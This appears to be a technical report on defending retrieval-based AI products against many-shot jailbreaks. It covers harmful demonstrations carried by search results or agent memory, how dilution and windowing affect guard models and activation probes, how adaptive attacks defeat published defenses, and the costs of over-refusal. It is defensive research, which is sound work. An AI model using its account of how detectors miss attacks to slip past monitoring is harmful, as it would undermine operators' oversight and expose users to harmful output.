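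When retrieved text is about as long as an ordinary search result, the evidence suggests that its content affects a model's safety more than its length does. Above about 100,000 tokens, length may also have an effect, and whether it makes a model more or less safe seems to depend on the model. An operator whose product accepts inputs that long has to test it with both harmless padding and harmful text.

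### Demonstrations delivered by a search

Zhao and colleagues also came closest to testing harmful demonstrations with a working retriever. In another experiment, they added records of 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories. When those records showed an agent completing the tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose and stayed high. Records of refusals largely prevented the rise, even when mixed with records of completed harmful tasks. However, the agent then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks.

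The length comparison showed that even the harmless records weakened safety, and retrieving more of them weakened it further. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the records' focus on getting things done, since a record of a completed task contains no example of when to stop.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar spread from narrow examples. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarize strategies from ordinary software repairs, then put those strategies in its context. Without retraining, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the lost refusals didn't lead to successful harmful code.

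*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field made it misbehave in others. Because that experiment changed the model's weights, it can't show what the same advice would do in a retrieved document.

Stored advice can mislead a model even when the advice contains no examples of misconduct. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose memories mix correct and subtly misleading entries on subjects such as health and finance. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 89% of the test questions in the first round, and models were much safer when they answered without the memory. The misleading entries are closer to documents with harmful answers than to harmful demonstrations.

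None of these experiments tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests when a search on the user's question retrieves stored dialogues of an assistant complying with such requests. The agents' memories contained short records of tasks, and the agents in Zhao's experiments received only three at a time. The many-shot studies used no search. The idea that a search could deliver a many-shot attack is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of research.

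This inference is reasonable because OpenAI's default search results can fit about forty short demonstrations, and Claude 2.0's refusals began to weaken with fewer than that. But a search may return only some of the demonstrations, and splitting a file into chunks can separate a question from its answer. The model may also treat a retrieved dialogue as reference material instead of continuing it. The power law from direct tests may not hold under those conditions.

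An operator can measure this by adding a known set of demonstrations to a test copy of its own store, running harmful test questions through the normal search, and counting how many demonstrations reach the model. It can then compare the model's refusal rate in this test with the rate when the same demonstrations go directly into the input. The difference would show how much protection the search provides, if any.

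### Auditing the store and the answers

Removing harmful documents is still worth doing, since a single article with the answer made Llama-3.1-8B about six times as likely to give it. But a document store free of harmful text does not guarantee safe answers, so an auditor can't certify a system by inspecting only its store. Automated inspection also has gaps. Llama Guard 3 did not flag 75% of the pages in Nawal's study, and *LongGuard* (2026) reports that guard models miss unsafe text when long harmless text surrounds it.

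The auditor therefore has to test the answers too, using the product's own search and instructions. Testing with random documents alone would make almost any model look safe. The four conditions in RAG-Safety-Bench are a good template if the auditor keeps the instructions the same wherever possible and counts refusals for lack of information separately.

Testing the model without its search also can't replace testing it with retrieved documents. An and colleagues developed jailbreak prompts against Llama-3-8B without retrieval, and most of the prompts failed once they added documents. But the same model answered plain harmful questions far more often with documents than without, so a test of the model alone could have overstated the risk from the jailbreak prompts and missed the risk from plain questions.

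## Auditing documents and prompts before the model reads them

An operator can test a product with its own search and instructions to learn how exposed it is to harmful demonstrations, but testing doesn't stop anyone from supplying them. That requires inspecting incoming documents and prompts, which the operator can do at several points before the model answers.

### What the audit looks for

The audit should look for a repeated pattern in which someone makes a request that the model should refuse and an assistant complies. Most safety filters sort passages into harmful and harmless, which isn't enough here because harmful demonstrations work as a group. The reply matters as much as the request, since recorded refusals helped protect the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested. A hundred harmful requests are therefore much less worrying if the assistant refused them.

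The audit also has to count the harmful demonstrations, since refusals weaken as they accumulate. The range of topics may matter too. If Xie and colleagues are right that a model infers what sort of document it is reading, 200 exchanges about twenty subjects are more likely than 200 about one subject to suggest an assistant that breaks every rule rather than just one. Finally, the user's last request is more suspicious if it continues the pattern than if it asks the model to summarize or classify the earlier exchanges.

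Suppose a content moderator gives a model 200 hateful posts and asks it to label each one by the group it attacks. Another user gives it 200 exchanges in which an assistant writes a hateful post on request, then asks for one more post. A guard model that recognizes 90% of hateful posts will flag about 180 in each input. An operator that blocks the attacker based on this count will also block the moderator, because the counts are about the same. If the system instead counts only exchanges in which an assistant complied, it will find none in the moderator's input and about 180 in the attacker's. The final requests also differ, since the moderator asks for labels and the attacker asks for more hate speech.

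Real cases can be harder to sort. The moderator might include fifty correctly labeled posts to show the model what to do. Those are also demonstrations in the same question-and-answer layout, but the answers are labels, which the model has no reason to refuse. A safety team might submit the 200 exchanges and ask which replies broke a policy. The team has a good reason, but the model still reads 200 harmful demonstrations, which stay in the context window for the next question. The audit should flag that input and record the final request with the flag, so that whoever chooses the response can treat the team differently from an attacker.

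### Four stages of inspection

1. When a document enters the store, the system records who submitted it, where it came from and when it last changed. It also saves a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does.
2. The system scans the whole document before adding it to the index.
3. When a search returns passages, the system checks them before they join the input.
4. Just before the model answers, the system scans the assembled input, including the conversation so far.

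Later checks depend on logging, though logging alone detects nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend logging each document's author and source, and then the identifier, search rank and hash of every passage that a search returns. An operator can use this log to find documents that changed suddenly or that repeatedly appear in inputs that led to safety violations.

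The operator can run its slowest and most accurate detector when a document enters the store, because nobody is waiting for an answer. It can also set a stricter threshold for documents than for users' prompts. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a catalogue entry for a small classifier that Meta built to detect attacks in prompts, explains that users need freedom in how they phrase things, while nobody expects a third-party document to contain text that resembles a prompt. That expectation is wrong for a store of support chats or saved AI conversations, where such text is normal.

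Scanning a document only when it is stored misses later changes, such as edits to a web page that the system fetches again. It also misses demonstrations spread across separate files. If a help desk stores each conversation as its own file, 200 harmful exchanges become 200 files with one exchange each, and no single file looks like a many-shot attack. The upload records would still show whether one account submitted them all.

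The check on retrieved passages covers any combination of files that a search returns. It can be quick, because the system can reuse a passage's earlier result if its hash matches the saved one. Zhang and colleagues also suggest watching for a document that ranks high in unrelated searches by different users, which may mean that somebody wrote it to be found. But checking retrieved passages doesn't cover text that the user pasted in or that remains from an earlier turn in the conversation.

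Only the scan of the assembled input covers all the sources together. If a user pastes in 30 harmful exchanges, a search adds 40, and earlier turns hold another 60, each source is under a limit of 64, but the model reads 130 demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues recommend also logging where outside text sits in the final input, because models tend to give more weight to text near the end.

Even this last scan can miss examples that each look minor. Claude 2.0 began to insult people after only about eight examples of insulting replies, and a detector built to find weapons instructions may not flag any of them. Suppose a detector gives each mildly abusive exchange a harm score of 0.1 and each ordinary exchange 0.01, and flags anything above 0.5. It would flag none of 200 abusive exchanges, even though their scores add up to 20, compared with 2 for 200 ordinary exchanges. The system should therefore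 keep the scores from every stage, not just a yes or no for each passage, and compare their total with the usual total for inputs of that length.

### Rules and perplexity filters

An operator can choose among several kinds of detector for these scans:

| Detector | What it examines | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Layout, role labels, fixed phrases | Almost none | Blind to meaning |
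| Perplexity filter | How predictable the text is | One extra pass through a model | Passes fluent harmful text |
| Guard model | Content, judged against a list of harms | A small model's run on each passage | Misses harmful text in long inputs |
| Language-model reviewer | Anything its instructions describe | Can approach the cost of the main model | Slow and expensive at scale |
| Probe | The main model's activations | Very low once trained | Needs access to the model's internals |

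*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes pattern rules as fast and consistent but liable to miss anything that depends on context. A rule could count lines that begin with a speaker's name, or questions followed by answers, but it would also flag interview transcripts and FAQs.

A detector that learns its own word patterns can have a similar problem. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined one that classified models' answers by their words, and found that it had learned to recognize the style of a tutorial instead of harmful intent. Some refusals resemble tutorials because they contain structured explanations, while harmful answers in narrative form don't. The experiment was on outputs, but rules for inputs rely on the same kind of surface feature, so they are more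 useful for choosing which inputs to examine more closely than for blocking them.

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model and rejects text that is too surprising:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum, over T tokens, of log P(token, given the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores far higher, so perplexity filters suit attacks that rely on strings of nonsense, but harmful demonstrations are usually fluent. When Chen and colleagues put such a filter in front of Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of many-shot attacks fell only from 63.5% to 56.5% on HarmBench and from 74.8% to 67.0% on AdvBench. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on HarmBench fell from 39.5% to 35.5%.

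The filter added about 0.9 seconds to a 64-shot query. Chen and colleagues couldn't try it on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it needs the probability of each token. It may even be less likely to flag longer attacks. Anil et al. found that harmful answers become more predictable as demonstrations accumulate, which should lower the input's average perplexity.

### Guard models and retrieved documents

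Guard models classify text by its meaning, which rules and perplexity filters can't do, but the text around a request can change how they classify it. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five guard models in *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, which they instructed to act as guards. Each model classified 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with the five closest matches from English Wikipedia.

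On average, the harmless documents changed the guard models' verdicts on 10.9% of requests. The rate ranged from about 3% to 24% across guards and was highest for Llama Guard 4, the newest of its family. The share of harmful requests that the guards passed as safe rose by 7.3 percentage points, so most of the changes went in the dangerous direction.

The guards also judged 54,179 answers from eight models twice, once with the documents attached to the question and once without. The answer was the same both times, but 8.4% of the verdicts changed. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, was the second most consistent of the five on requests and the least consistent on answers, so an operator has to test a guard separately for each job.

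A single document was enough to cause the problem, and adding more made it only slightly worse. Unrelated documents usually changed fewer of the guards' verdicts than relevant ones did, but Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on requests more often with unrelated ones. The guards also changed about 14% of their verdicts on 1,569 harmless requests, which the researchers took from tests of over-refusal.

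She and her colleagues tried two fixes. When they set gpt-oss-120B to reason at length, its rate of changed verdicts fell by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. They couldn't use the results for gpt-oss-20B, which ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. They also rewrote the guards' instructions to mention the retrieved documents and tell the guards to ignore them. This helped all five guards with answers but only three with requests, and the gains were small.

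These experiments measure whether a guard's verdicts are consistent rather than accurate, so a guard that called everything safe would get a perfect score. Consistency is also the right goal only when the retrieved documents are harmless, because a guard that ignored them would miss any demonstrations they contained. An operator can keep verdicts consistent and still catch demonstrations by having the guard judge the user's request alone, scanning the documents separately, and adding up the demonstrations found in both.

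Long inputs are even harder for guard models to check. *LongGuard* tested 15 guard models, counting strict and loose settings separately, on short harmful texts surrounded by harmless Wikipedia text. On average, the guards recognized 76% of the harmful inputs at 256 words but only 25% at 32,768 words. Their accuracy on safe inputs hardly changed. When copies of the harmful text filled the same space, detection fell much less, from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of the input that was harmful.

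When demonstrations fill an input, little other text dilutes them, and six of the guards recognized an average of 74% of 320 many-shot attacks. But one of them, YuFeng-XGuard, recognized only 11%, because on 88% of the attacks the demonstrations disrupted its output so much that it gave no usable verdict. A system should flag inputs that get no usable verdict, since passing them would let these attacks through.

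### Splitting long inputs into windows

The obvious remedy for dilution is to split a long input into windows and scan each one. Some detectors require this. Meta's *Prompt Guard* describes a classifier that reads only 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends scanning the segments of a longer prompt in parallel. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the manual for a commercial product, describes windows of 32 to 512 tokens that overlap so that context isn't lost at a boundary. F5 warns that small windows run faster but may miss important context. For demonstrations, the overlap should be at least as long as a typical exchange, or some windows will contain a request without its reply.

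*LongGuard* tested splitting inputs into windows of 64 to 512 words and calling an input unsafe if any window was. For inputs of 32,768 words, 256-word windows raised the average F1 across six guards from 40 to 78 out of 100. F1 combines the share of unsafe inputs that a guard finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Splitting made the guards slightly worse on inputs of 256 words, so the final system chose the window size by input length and didn't split where that worked best. It recognized all 320 many-shot attacks, but that test set contained no harmless inputs, so a guard that flagged everything would have had the same score.

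False positives accumulate as the number of windows grows. If each window has a false-positive rate p, errors are independent and one flagged window is enough to flag the input, then the chance of flagging a harmless input with N windows is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless windows would flag about 9.5% of harmless inputs that are 100 windows long. A million-token input makes about 1,950 windows of 512 tokens even without overlap, and the detector would flag 86% of harmless inputs of that length. To flag only 1% of harmless 100-window inputs, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless window in 10,000.

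In practice, false flags tend to cluster in the same inputs rather than occur independently. A security manual with a false flag in one window is likely to have several, while most cookbooks have none. For the same rate per window, clustering lowers the share of inputs with at least one false flag. It also concentrates false flags on particular people, such as moderators and security researchers, who may find the product unusable even when the overall rate looks acceptable.

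Because many-shot attacks spread over many windows, the system can require more than one flag. Requiring two flagged windows out of 100 would cut the false-positive rate in the example from 9.5% to about 0.5%. An attack with 200 exchanges of 200 tokens fills about 79 windows, so a detector that recognized only 30% of them would still flag about 24.

But clustered errors make this rule less reliable than calculated. The moderator's 200 hateful posts would trigger many windows at once, so the detector has to look for compliance, not just hateful text. The rule would also miss a single dangerous passage. An operator therefore needs two thresholds, a high one that a single window can trigger and a lower one that several windows must pass. The number of windows required should grow with the length of the input, since even a harmless million-token input would produce about two false flags on average.

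### Language-model reviewers

An operator can give a language model written instructions to check an input for a series of harmful requests, including whether an assistant complied and whether the last request continues the series. The Frontier Model Forum considers such reviewers simple to set up and adjust, but notes that cost and delay rise with the amount of text. Smaller models are cheaper but may be less accurate. Human reviewers can judge unclear cases that automated systems can't, but they are slow, and users may not want them to read private conversations.

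Reviewer models are easiest to justify at storage, where each document needs only one review however often a search returns it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewing every assembled input can double the cost of a service if the reviewer is as capable as the main model. That cost led the team at Google DeepMind to develop probes.

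### Probes for Gemini

A probe reads activations that the main model computes anyway, so it can check the assembled input while the model processes it, before the answer begins. Researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs but tested them on long ones too. The long attacks contained a harmful request before, after or within a large body of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

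| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-average attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
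| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as reviewer | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, so long inputs dilute its signal too. Suppose that 200 harmful tokens score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the system flags any input with an average above zero. The system flags an input of 1,000 tokens, where the average is 0.2, but misses one of 100,000 tokens, where the average is about −0.99. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it scores as most relevant, but this wasn't enough on long inputs.

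A probe that uses only the highest scores can't lose a harmful passage in this way, but like a detector that scans many windows, it is prone to false positives. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance. The version in the table flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, and a version with fewer parts flagged 8%.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This reduces the influence of a single stray token and prevents the rest of the input from diluting a harmful passage's score. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs gave similar results but took 22 times the resources, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory.

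The team also combined the selected probe with a reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's score settled a case when it was very low or very high, and only the cases in between went to the reviewer. With about 8% of cases going to the reviewer, the combination had a lower error rate than either one alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using the reviewer every time. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

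The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewer missed 21%. The probe also flagged 7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. It is better suited to detecting one harmful request in a large amount of code than a run of mild demonstrations, because it uses the highest average as its score, so 200 slightly suspicious passages score the same as one.

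### Probes that remember earlier text

A probe with a memory could in principle accumulate evidence. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. Their probe updates a small internal state at every token, so each score reflects the earlier text as well as the current token. They trained it on more than a million chunks of AI agents' work sessions, with a separate label for each request, action or explanation. A refusal therefore counts as harmless even when it follows a harmful request, and an audit for demonstrations needs to make the same distinction.

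At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a Chinese language model used as a reviewer, detected 72.7%. The comparison somewhat favors the probe because it specializes in cyber misuse, while Kimi K3 is a general model that judged each chunk in one call. On single requests outside a session, Kimi K3 and the two other reviewers did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

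Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by session because one false flag can interrupt a whole session of harmless work. The same reasoning applies to audits of long inputs, where the rate of false flags per input, not per window, matters to users. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. However, both the probe and the reviewers became worse at detecting harmful chunks as the preceding text grew longer, and only 29 test sessions were long enough to measure this beyond 128,000 tokens.

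Running the probe took little computing power but still slowed the service. With 64 people using the model at once, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's processors, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate processor cut that loss to 0.6%. The Frontier Model Forum says developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model.

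Both teams trained their probes to detect cyber misuse, so an operator can't assume that the probes would recognize a long series of insults or bad medical advice. The operator has to test any detector directly on harmful demonstrations. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varies the share of a long input that is harmful and the position of the harmful parts, and the same design would work here. An operator could insert 10, 50 and 200 harmful exchanges into ordinary inputs, first in one block and then scattered. It could also add an equal number of harmful texts supplied for labeling, to measure how often the detector confuses them with demonstrations.

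## Choosing a response to a flagged input

Once the audit has flagged an input, the operator has to decide what to do with it. A flag can be wrong, and a correct one may concern a document that the user has never seen, so the strictest response isn't always the best. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks spread over a conversation, notes that defenses on the input side can change a prompt or block it, and its software can run several in a row. From mildest to strictest, the main options are:

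| Response | When it fits | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | The evidence is weak, or the user may have a good reason | Possibly more cautious answers |
| Add an example of a refusal | The input clearly contains demonstrations, but the user's purpose is unclear | Possible refusal of a harmless request |
| Remove the suspect passages | The passages came from a search or a file | An answer that may lack something useful |
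| Shorten the input | The detector can't tell which passages are to blame | Loss of harmless material as well |
| Refuse | The user supplied the demonstrations and asks for one more harmful answer | No answer |

### Early tests of warnings and refusal examples

In 2024, Anthropic tested the two mildest responses on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots. In one test, the researchers put 20 other harmful questions, each with Claude 2.0's refusal, before the harmful demonstrations. For 205-shot attacks, this cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have helped, but the researchers considered a defense that must grow with the attack impractical.

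The other test added one warning before the demonstrations and another after the final question. The first told the model that the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it should consider the intent and feel free to refuse. The second, a single sentence, reminded the model of its principles. Together, the warnings cut the attack's success rate to 2%.

According to the paper's main text, these rates are for deceptive requests alone, but according to its appendix, the questions came from every category. The appendix is probably right, since Claude 2.0's success rates at 205 shots in the earlier experiments averaged 59% over the four categories and 73% for deception.

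Anthropic didn't measure how much the warnings reduced the model's usefulness, and a model that has just read an invitation to refuse may well turn down borderline questions. The tests also don't prove that warnings work better than examples, because the example refusals appeared only at the start, 205 harmful demonstrations before the question, while one of the warnings came right at the end.

### One refusal at the end

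Chen and colleagues tested the effect of position directly. Their defense, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange after the user's request. In it, a user asks how to bypass security checks and an assistant declines. They expected this exchange to counteract the drift that harmful demonstrations cause in the model's activations.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal example cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed at the start of the input, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end. The small reduction at the start is consistent with Anthropic's result.

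Placing the same example at the end of the input reduced the success rate on HarmBench to between 3.5% and 4.5% on all four main models, down from about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test with 32 to 256 shots, the rate didn't rise above 4.2% on any of four models, including DeepSeek-V3.

SafeEnd's measured side effects were small. It added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query on Llama. No model lost more than 0.7 points on seven tests of ordinary ability, two of which used long documents. The researchers also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and OKTest, a set of everyday questions. Llama's rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. The largest change was on Qwen2.5-7B, where over-refusal on OKTest doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

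### How far to trust the SafeEnd result

None of the attackers in these experiments knew about the defense, because all four attack methods are older than SafeEnd. Chen and colleagues leave attacks adapted to it for future work. Their example is now public and is the same for every model.

Adapted attacks have defeated other defenses. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks built against JBShield, a published defense that reads a model's activations. In the strongest setting, the detector missed the attacks and about half of them succeeded, although a second stage of the defense lowered that rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests giving testers full knowledge of the defenses, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers can. SafeEnd hasn't passed a test of that kind, so its 4% figure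 applies only to attackers who don't know it is there.

The model may also sometimes respond to the added exchange instead of the user's request, because the input now ends with a different question and a refusal. If the model continues from there, its output is harmless and the attack counts as a failure, even though the model never addressed the request. This is worth checking because the success rates of two attacks that escalate over a conversation dropped to exactly 0.0% on all four models and both sets of requests, in one case from 100%.

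The ability tests provide some reassurance, because the models could hardly have kept their scores if they had ignored the questions. But those questions didn't follow a long harmful dialogue. The theory doesn't resolve the question either. In the paper's formula, the added example shifts the activation for the user's request, but in models like Llama and Qwen, activations depend only on earlier text, so an example placed after the request can't change them. It can only affect what the model writes next, which could be a real refusal or a continuation of the wrong exchange.

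To help tell these apart, a tester could replace the refusal with a harmless control exchange of the same length, perhaps about the weather. If attacks failed just as often, something other than the refusal would be stopping them. The tester could also read a sample of replies to see whether they address the user's request. Chen and colleagues report neither check.

The third gap is over-refusal on long inputs. The researchers measured over-refusal only with XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts don't come after hundreds of harmful exchanges, and they scored the long documents only for correct answers. If an operator uses SafeEnd on flagged inputs, most of the honest users affected would be people like the moderator who submits 200 hateful posts for labeling. A refusal placed right after that request might make the model decline to label the posts. The operator can test this by running SafeEnd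 on the harmful labeling texts it used to test its detector.

### Refusal examples that match the attack

SafeEnd uses the same example every time. A different team, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, choose examples to suit each input:

1. The operator builds a pool of harmful requests with refusals. The researchers started with 50,000.
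2. When a new type of attack appears, the operator adds examples of it, again with refusals. The researchers added 100 for each attack.
3. For every input, a search finds the few examples that resemble it most. The system puts them ahead of the input, along with an instruction to answer safely.

On three small open models, a 50-shot attack succeeded 45.4% of the time on average without a defense and 7.4% with Safety Context Retrieval. A fixed set of refusal examples reduced the rate only to 20.3%, so matching the examples to the attack helped. With Safety Context Retrieval, the rate ranged from 0.5% on Llama-3.1-8B to 14.0% on Qwen2.5-7B.

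These examples also came before the harmful demonstrations, where refusals did little in the SafeEnd tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that fixed examples in that position cut attack success from 34.5% to 14.5%, while the SafeEnd paper reports a drop from 63.5% to 55.0%. The teams used different demonstrations and judges, so an operator shouldn't expect either result to hold for its own product.

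Safety Context Retrieval takes much more time and memory than SafeEnd. With four examples per input, a run of general-knowledge questions took 81.4 seconds instead of 48.9. Memory use rose from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, almost entirely because of the model that searches the pool. That model would add proportionally less to a large commercial system. Average scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

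The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail against attacks unlike any in its pool. One attack still succeeded 20.4% of the time even after they had added 100 examples of it. They didn't test over-refusal, which could be a particular problem here. If a pharmacist asks what dose of a drug is dangerous, the search will probably return refusals of the harmful requests that sound most like that question.

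### Training a model in advance

An operator that controls its model's weights can keep a more cautious version ready and send flagged inputs there, since it can't retrain the model each time it flags an input. MUSE and MTSA could produce such a version, although both were designed for attacks that unfold over a conversation, not for many-shot inputs.

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) searched for conversations that led a model to give harmful answers, then trained it to prefer safe replies both at the end of those conversations and at risky points along the way. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of their own strongest attack fell from 36.0% to 1.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 78.5% to 47.5%, perhaps because the training data came from attacks on Llama. Llama's score for conversation quality fell from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10.

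*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacking model and a target model against each other for three rounds, judging each reply by how the conversation ended. The final attacker succeeded 74.5% of the time against the original Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 23.5% of the time against the trained version. The method used 2,158 tokens, 20% more than the 1,792 used when training on only the last turn. (The paper gives 17%, apparently because it divided by the larger number.) The method's effect on over-refusal is unclear, because the paper's text reports a rise of 5.62% while its results table shows the rate on XSTest falling for both models.

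The many-shot results for these methods come from Chen and colleagues, who were arguing for a competing method. On Llama-3.1-8B, MUSE lowered the attack success rate from 63.5% to 25.0% after 4.2 hours of training, and MTSA lowered it to 28.0% after 5.5 hours. MUSE also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 9.0% to 28.0%.

The SafeEnd paper reports that MUSE lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics by 2.3 points, but Yan and colleagues had found no loss on Llama-3-8B. Another reason for caution about this comparison is that one set of scores may belong to the wrong model. On three ability tests, the starting scores that the SafeEnd paper gives for Llama-3.1-8B match, after rounding, those that Yan and colleagues published for the older Llama-3-8B.

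If the over-refusal figure is roughly right, an operator shouldn't give the retrained model to everyone. Sending it only flagged inputs would spare most honest users needless refusals, though moderators and security researchers whose work often triggers flags would still encounter them.

### Removing passages or shortening the input

Warnings, added refusals and retraining all leave the harmful demonstrations in the input. SafeEnd assumes that the defender can't edit what the attacker supplied. That is often true of text a user pastes in, but a system with retrieval assembles much of the input itself and can leave out flagged passages.

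Removal works best when the suspect passages are separate from the request. If a search returns ten passages and the audit flags one, the model can answer from the other nine. The system should scan the input again after the removal, because demonstrations in the remaining passages or earlier turns may still be harmful in combination. If it fetches a replacement passage, it has to check that too.

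Removing the demonstrations also helps when a user really is asking for something harmful, because the model then processes the request under the conditions its safety training prepared it for.

If a flagged passage is removed, an honest user may lose the only passage that contained the answer. The model should therefore tell the user that it left something out, or the user may conclude that the information doesn't exist. Removal doesn't suit a content moderator, who needs to see the suspect passages to label them.

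Shortening the input is cruder, but it can help when many slightly suspicious passages add up to a high total score and none stands out. With fewer demonstrations left, the model is more likely to refuse. Shortening also removes harmless text, so someone who asks about a long contract could get a confident answer based on only half of its clauses.

For some tasks, the system can split a flagged input instead of shortening it. It could give the model the moderator's 200 posts in ten batches of 20, each in a fresh context window, and the moderator would still get every label. Splitting doesn't work for questions that depend on the whole document.

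### When refusal blocks honest users

Refusal is the right choice when a user has written or pasted in the demonstrations and the final request continues the pattern. It is easy to implement and doesn't rely on the model resisting the demonstrations. But it also denies an answer to every user whose harmless input is flagged by mistake. If the audit flags 1% of harmless inputs, refusing every flagged input turns away one harmless request in 100, while a milder response that makes the model refuse a tenth of them turns away one in 1,000.

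Refusal is most harmful when the flagged text comes from a shared store. Suppose a company's assistant answers 20,000 questions a day, and someone adds a page of harmful demonstrations that turns up in 5% of searches. If the system refuses every flagged input, 1,000 questions a day will go unanswered, even though the detector is working perfectly and the people asking did nothing wrong. An attacker could therefore disrupt the service without jailbreaking the model, just by adding one page that reliably triggers the detector.

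If the system leaves the page out of the answer instead, those 1,000 people still get answers from the other passages. The operator can also remove the page from the index so later searches don't return it. That decision needs stronger evidence than leaving the page out of a single answer, because a false flag would hide a useful page from everyone. A person should review the decision, and the page can stay out of search results in the meantime.

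Refusal also becomes less effective against someone who keeps trying. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compared how many harmful requests got through with and without a filter that blocks suspicious prompts. The number with the filter was 56% of the number without it after one attempt per request, and 88% after 100 varied attempts. Removing passages may have the same weakness, because it depends on the same kind of detector.

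The operator can therefore base its choice largely on where the demonstrations came from. If they came from retrieved passages, the system should remove them by default and refuse only if the rest of the input is still suspicious. If they came from an uploaded file, the system can set the flagged part aside and ask the user what to do with it. If they are in the user's own message, the final request matters most. A request to classify the exchanges calls for a warning or smaller batches, while a request for one more harmful answer calls for a refusal. In every case, the system should tell the user what it did and offer a way to continue, such as asking again without the flagged file.

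## Filtering what the model produces

A many-shot attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer. Checking the response for such an answer works the same way whether the demonstrations came from a pasted message, an uploaded file or a search. The response is also much shorter than the input, so it contains little harmless text that could obscure the harmful content.

A response check can also catch harm that an input audit cannot find, such as the unsafe answers models gave after reading safe Wikipedia paragraphs.

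*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that its output filter mitigates. The team at Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded prototype of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for bounties of up to $15,000, and none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. This is weak evidence for the output filter alone, because the prototype also had an input filter and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

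### What a response check can miss

Some answers are harmful only in context. "Yes, you can take both together" is good advice for some pairs of medicines and dangerous for others, and a filter that checks only the answer can't distinguish these cases. It can also wrongly flag a moderator's report that quotes twenty hateful posts, because its input doesn't include the user's request for labels.

Chat products usually display an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the end can't prevent the user from seeing it. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer is stopped when the estimate passes a threshold. The user still has whatever text appeared before the stop. In the bounty program, a software error let participants see up to 128 more tokens, or about 96 words, after a flag,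 which made one report look like a complete bypass until the team found the error.

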